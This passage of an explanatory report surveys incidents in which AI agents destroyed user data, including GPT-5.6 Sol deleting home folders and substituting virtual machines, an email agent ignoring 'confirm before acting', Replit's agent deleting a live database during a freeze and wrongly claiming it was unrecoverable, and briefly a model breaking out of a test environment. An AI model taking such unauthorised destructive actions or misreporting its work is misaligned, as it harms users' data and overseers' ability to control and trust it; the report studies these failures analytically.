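Railway's interface was dangerous for people too. Eleven days earlier, a customer had used the same command to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleted the wrong one (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post, on Railway's support forum, doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, whereas customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same delay to the command.

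### Deleted home folders

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers complained that Sol, its most capable version, had deleted their data. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, describes three cases:

- Joey Kudish said that the agent finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he hadn't asked for. It gave a wrong or incomplete path to a second agent, which started deleting files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.
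- Bruno Lemos said that the agent had cleared a live database. His screenshot shows only the agent's own explanation, which was that it had run destructive tests by mistake.
- Matt Shumer said that the agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. According to Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, he had allowed it to run with fewer restrictions than normal, and it worked alone for more than an hour before he stopped it.

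OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that an agent had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux says this most often happened when users had given the agent full access to their computer without a sandbox or automatic review. The agent tried to create a temporary folder by changing HOME, the setting that normally gives the location of the user's files. It then made what Sottiaux calls "an honest mistake" and deleted the real home folder.

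The agent may have changed the setting in one command and run the deletion in another, where HOME still had its usual value. If so, it acted on information that no longer applied, much like an agent with a stale observation. Sottiaux doesn't give enough detail to confirm this. His explanation also doesn't cover Lemos's database or the unrequested cleanup on Kudish's computer.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI had evidence that it went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates were low (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In one internal case that Ticong describes, a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces. The user may have lost unsaved work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting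 user files when given full access*, OpenAI found that telling the model to be especially persistent made such behaviour worse.

Nolan's article discusses the deletions alongside an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, but a model that gets around its restrictions poses a different problem from one that deletes the wrong folder.

### Standing instructions that didn't hold

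Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her email agent to "confirm before acting", but in February 2026 it began deleting her inbox without asking, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from an accountancy body, Yue said she had tested the agent on a dummy inbox, but the real one was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. She called this a "rookie mistake". ICAEW doesn't report how many emails she lost or whether she recovered them.

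Her explanation is plausible, because agents in the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues behaved the same way after compaction. But a few of them did so even though the summary had kept the instruction, so the deletion alone doesn't show that Yue's agent had lost the instruction. The case also shows that a successful trial can mislead, because a dummy inbox that fits in the agent's context doesn't test what happens when an inbox is too large to fit.

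In July 2025, an agent made by Replit broke a similar instruction. Jason Lemkin, the founder of an online business community, was using the agent to build software and had told it not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change.

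Nobody has shown why the agent went ahead. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025), but this is only its own later explanation. It may have misunderstood the freeze, lost the instruction or ignored it to finish something else. Two days later, Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds. He concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). An instruction in the context doesn't remove an agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company promised better safeguards.

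The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he later did so with Replit's rollback feature. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The agent may have relied on outdated knowledge or made the claim up. A user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

### Human error or agent error at Amazon

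Companies and reporters sometimes disagree about whether an agent caused a loss. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let an agent called Kiro change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service for customers was disrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

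Amazon blames user error, saying that someone had set up a role with the wrong permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The disruption was limited to one region and to AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

These explanations are compatible. Excessive permissions explain how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon called AI's involvement "a coincidence", which is hard to assess without the company's internal report on the outage. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems. That would be a sensible response to either kind of error, though The Decoder says it fits poorly with Amazon's explanation.

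### Which failures the evidence supports

The table separates what the public evidence supports from what can only be inferred. It also gives a judgment about whether narrower permissions alone would have prevented the loss.

| Incident | Supported by evidence | Only inferred | Would narrower permissions have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Early mistake carried forward | Why the agent assumed that the folder existed | No, because it needed to move those files |
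| PocketOS | Unauthorised step | Mistaken belief that only the staging environment would be affected | Yes, with a token limited to web addresses |
| GPT-5.6 home folders | Wrong target; also an unrequested cleanup in Kudish's case | Outdated assumption about HOME | Yes, with access only to the project folder |
| Yue's inbox | Action without the required approval | Instruction lost when the context was shortened | Yes, if the agent couldn't delete emails before she approved |
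| Replit | Changes during a freeze | Misread or lost instruction | Yes, without write access to the live database |
| Amazon | Excessive permissions | Misjudgment by the agent | Probably, if its role couldn't delete the environment |

Narrower permissions would probably have prevented five of the six losses. This fits the argument that broad access turns ordinary errors into serious harm, but the right permission is easier to identify after a loss. Yue wanted the agent to delete some emails eventually, so permanently removing its ability to delete would have made it less useful. She needed software that blocked each deletion until she approved it.

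In Gupta's case, the agent's permissions matched the task. A sandbox that protected the rest of his computer would still have let the agent overwrite the files he wanted to move. He needed a check that the destination folder existed, or a backup of the files.

### How one failure hides another

The failures can also occur in sequence. On Kudish's computer, the first agent started a cleanup that wasn't part of its task, then gave the second agent the wrong location. The second agent may have done exactly what it was told. Checking its work against its instructions wouldn't have revealed either mistake, because the instructions were already wrong.

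The deleted virtual machines show how an earlier approval can appear to justify a new plan. The user had approved deleting three machines by name, and the agent deleted three others. A check that compared only the number and type of deletions would have missed the error. The agent needed new approval as soon as it chose different machines.

The office agent could combine all three failures. Suppose that on Monday it takes "old" to mean customers who have bought nothing for two years, and saves a list of them. On Tuesday, one of these customers places an order. On Wednesday, the agent checks its plan against the saved list, finds that they match and starts deleting. They match because both come from the same misreading, and the list still includes Tuesday's customer because the agent hasn't read the database since Monday. The database then reports that each deletion has succeeded, so the agent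 gets no sign that anything is wrong.

Rereading the database on Wednesday would save Tuesday's customer, but it could make the misreading harder to notice. If the agent reported that it had left out one customer because of a new order, the manager might assume it had checked the other accounts just as carefully.

None of the six incident reports documents this whole sequence, and none clearly shows a stale observation. That doesn't mean stale observations are rare, since they are harder to identify than a deleted database. An investigator has to know what the agent read, when it read it and what the source contained when the agent acted.

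### Why the reports give no failure rate

Incident databases don't count the tasks that agents complete safely, and their incident counts are hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one, so a hundred similar losses may appear as one incident. It lists five reports for the Replit deletion and one for Gemini CLI, but these figures reflect how much coverage each incident received, not the number or severity of losses.

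The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents automatically from the news, can combine separate cases into one entry. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) groups several developers' losses as one incident. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the deletion of a user's files with a security flaw that could let someone steal data. Counting entries therefore doesn't give the number of separate losses or separate causes.

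Some losses may be reported only on a support forum. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports that Railway's built-in agent was asked to analyse a connection error but instead deleted the database and set up an empty one. Railway says its agent now holds destructive changes for the user to review, but the post doesn't establish whether this safeguard existed at the time.

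The same number of public cases could fit very different failure rates. Suppose 20 losses become public. If users report every loss and agents have done 100,000 jobs, the rate is one in 5,000. If users report only one loss in ten and agents have done ten million jobs, the rate is one in 50,000. These figures are invented, but a real estimate would need the share of losses that users report and the number of jobs that agents have done, and both are missing.

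Companies are better placed to provide these figures. OpenAI called the file deletions extremely rare, but nobody can calculate a rate from a handful of reports without knowing the number of sessions in which users had given the agent full access. The low rates in the system card come from tests, not from a count of users' losses. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions comes closer to what is needed, but it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged.

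OpenAI already estimates rates for some other kinds of unwanted behaviour before it releases a model. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and uses automatic labels to find replies that break its rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 replies per 100,000 would break the harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method against known rates for GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2.

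The same approach would be harder to use for deletions. A chat reply depends only on the earlier conversation, but an agent's next action also depends on the files and systems it can reach. OpenAI would need a safe copy of those files and systems to see what the new model deleted. It would also have to sample enough long jobs, including some with full access and no sandbox, to find rare losses.

Averted losses are even harder to count. If a sandbox blocks a deletion and the agent finds a safer way to finish, the user may never know. A log of blocked actions would help, but it would also include harmless ones. To estimate how many losses the sandbox prevented, someone would have to work out what each blocked action would have done.
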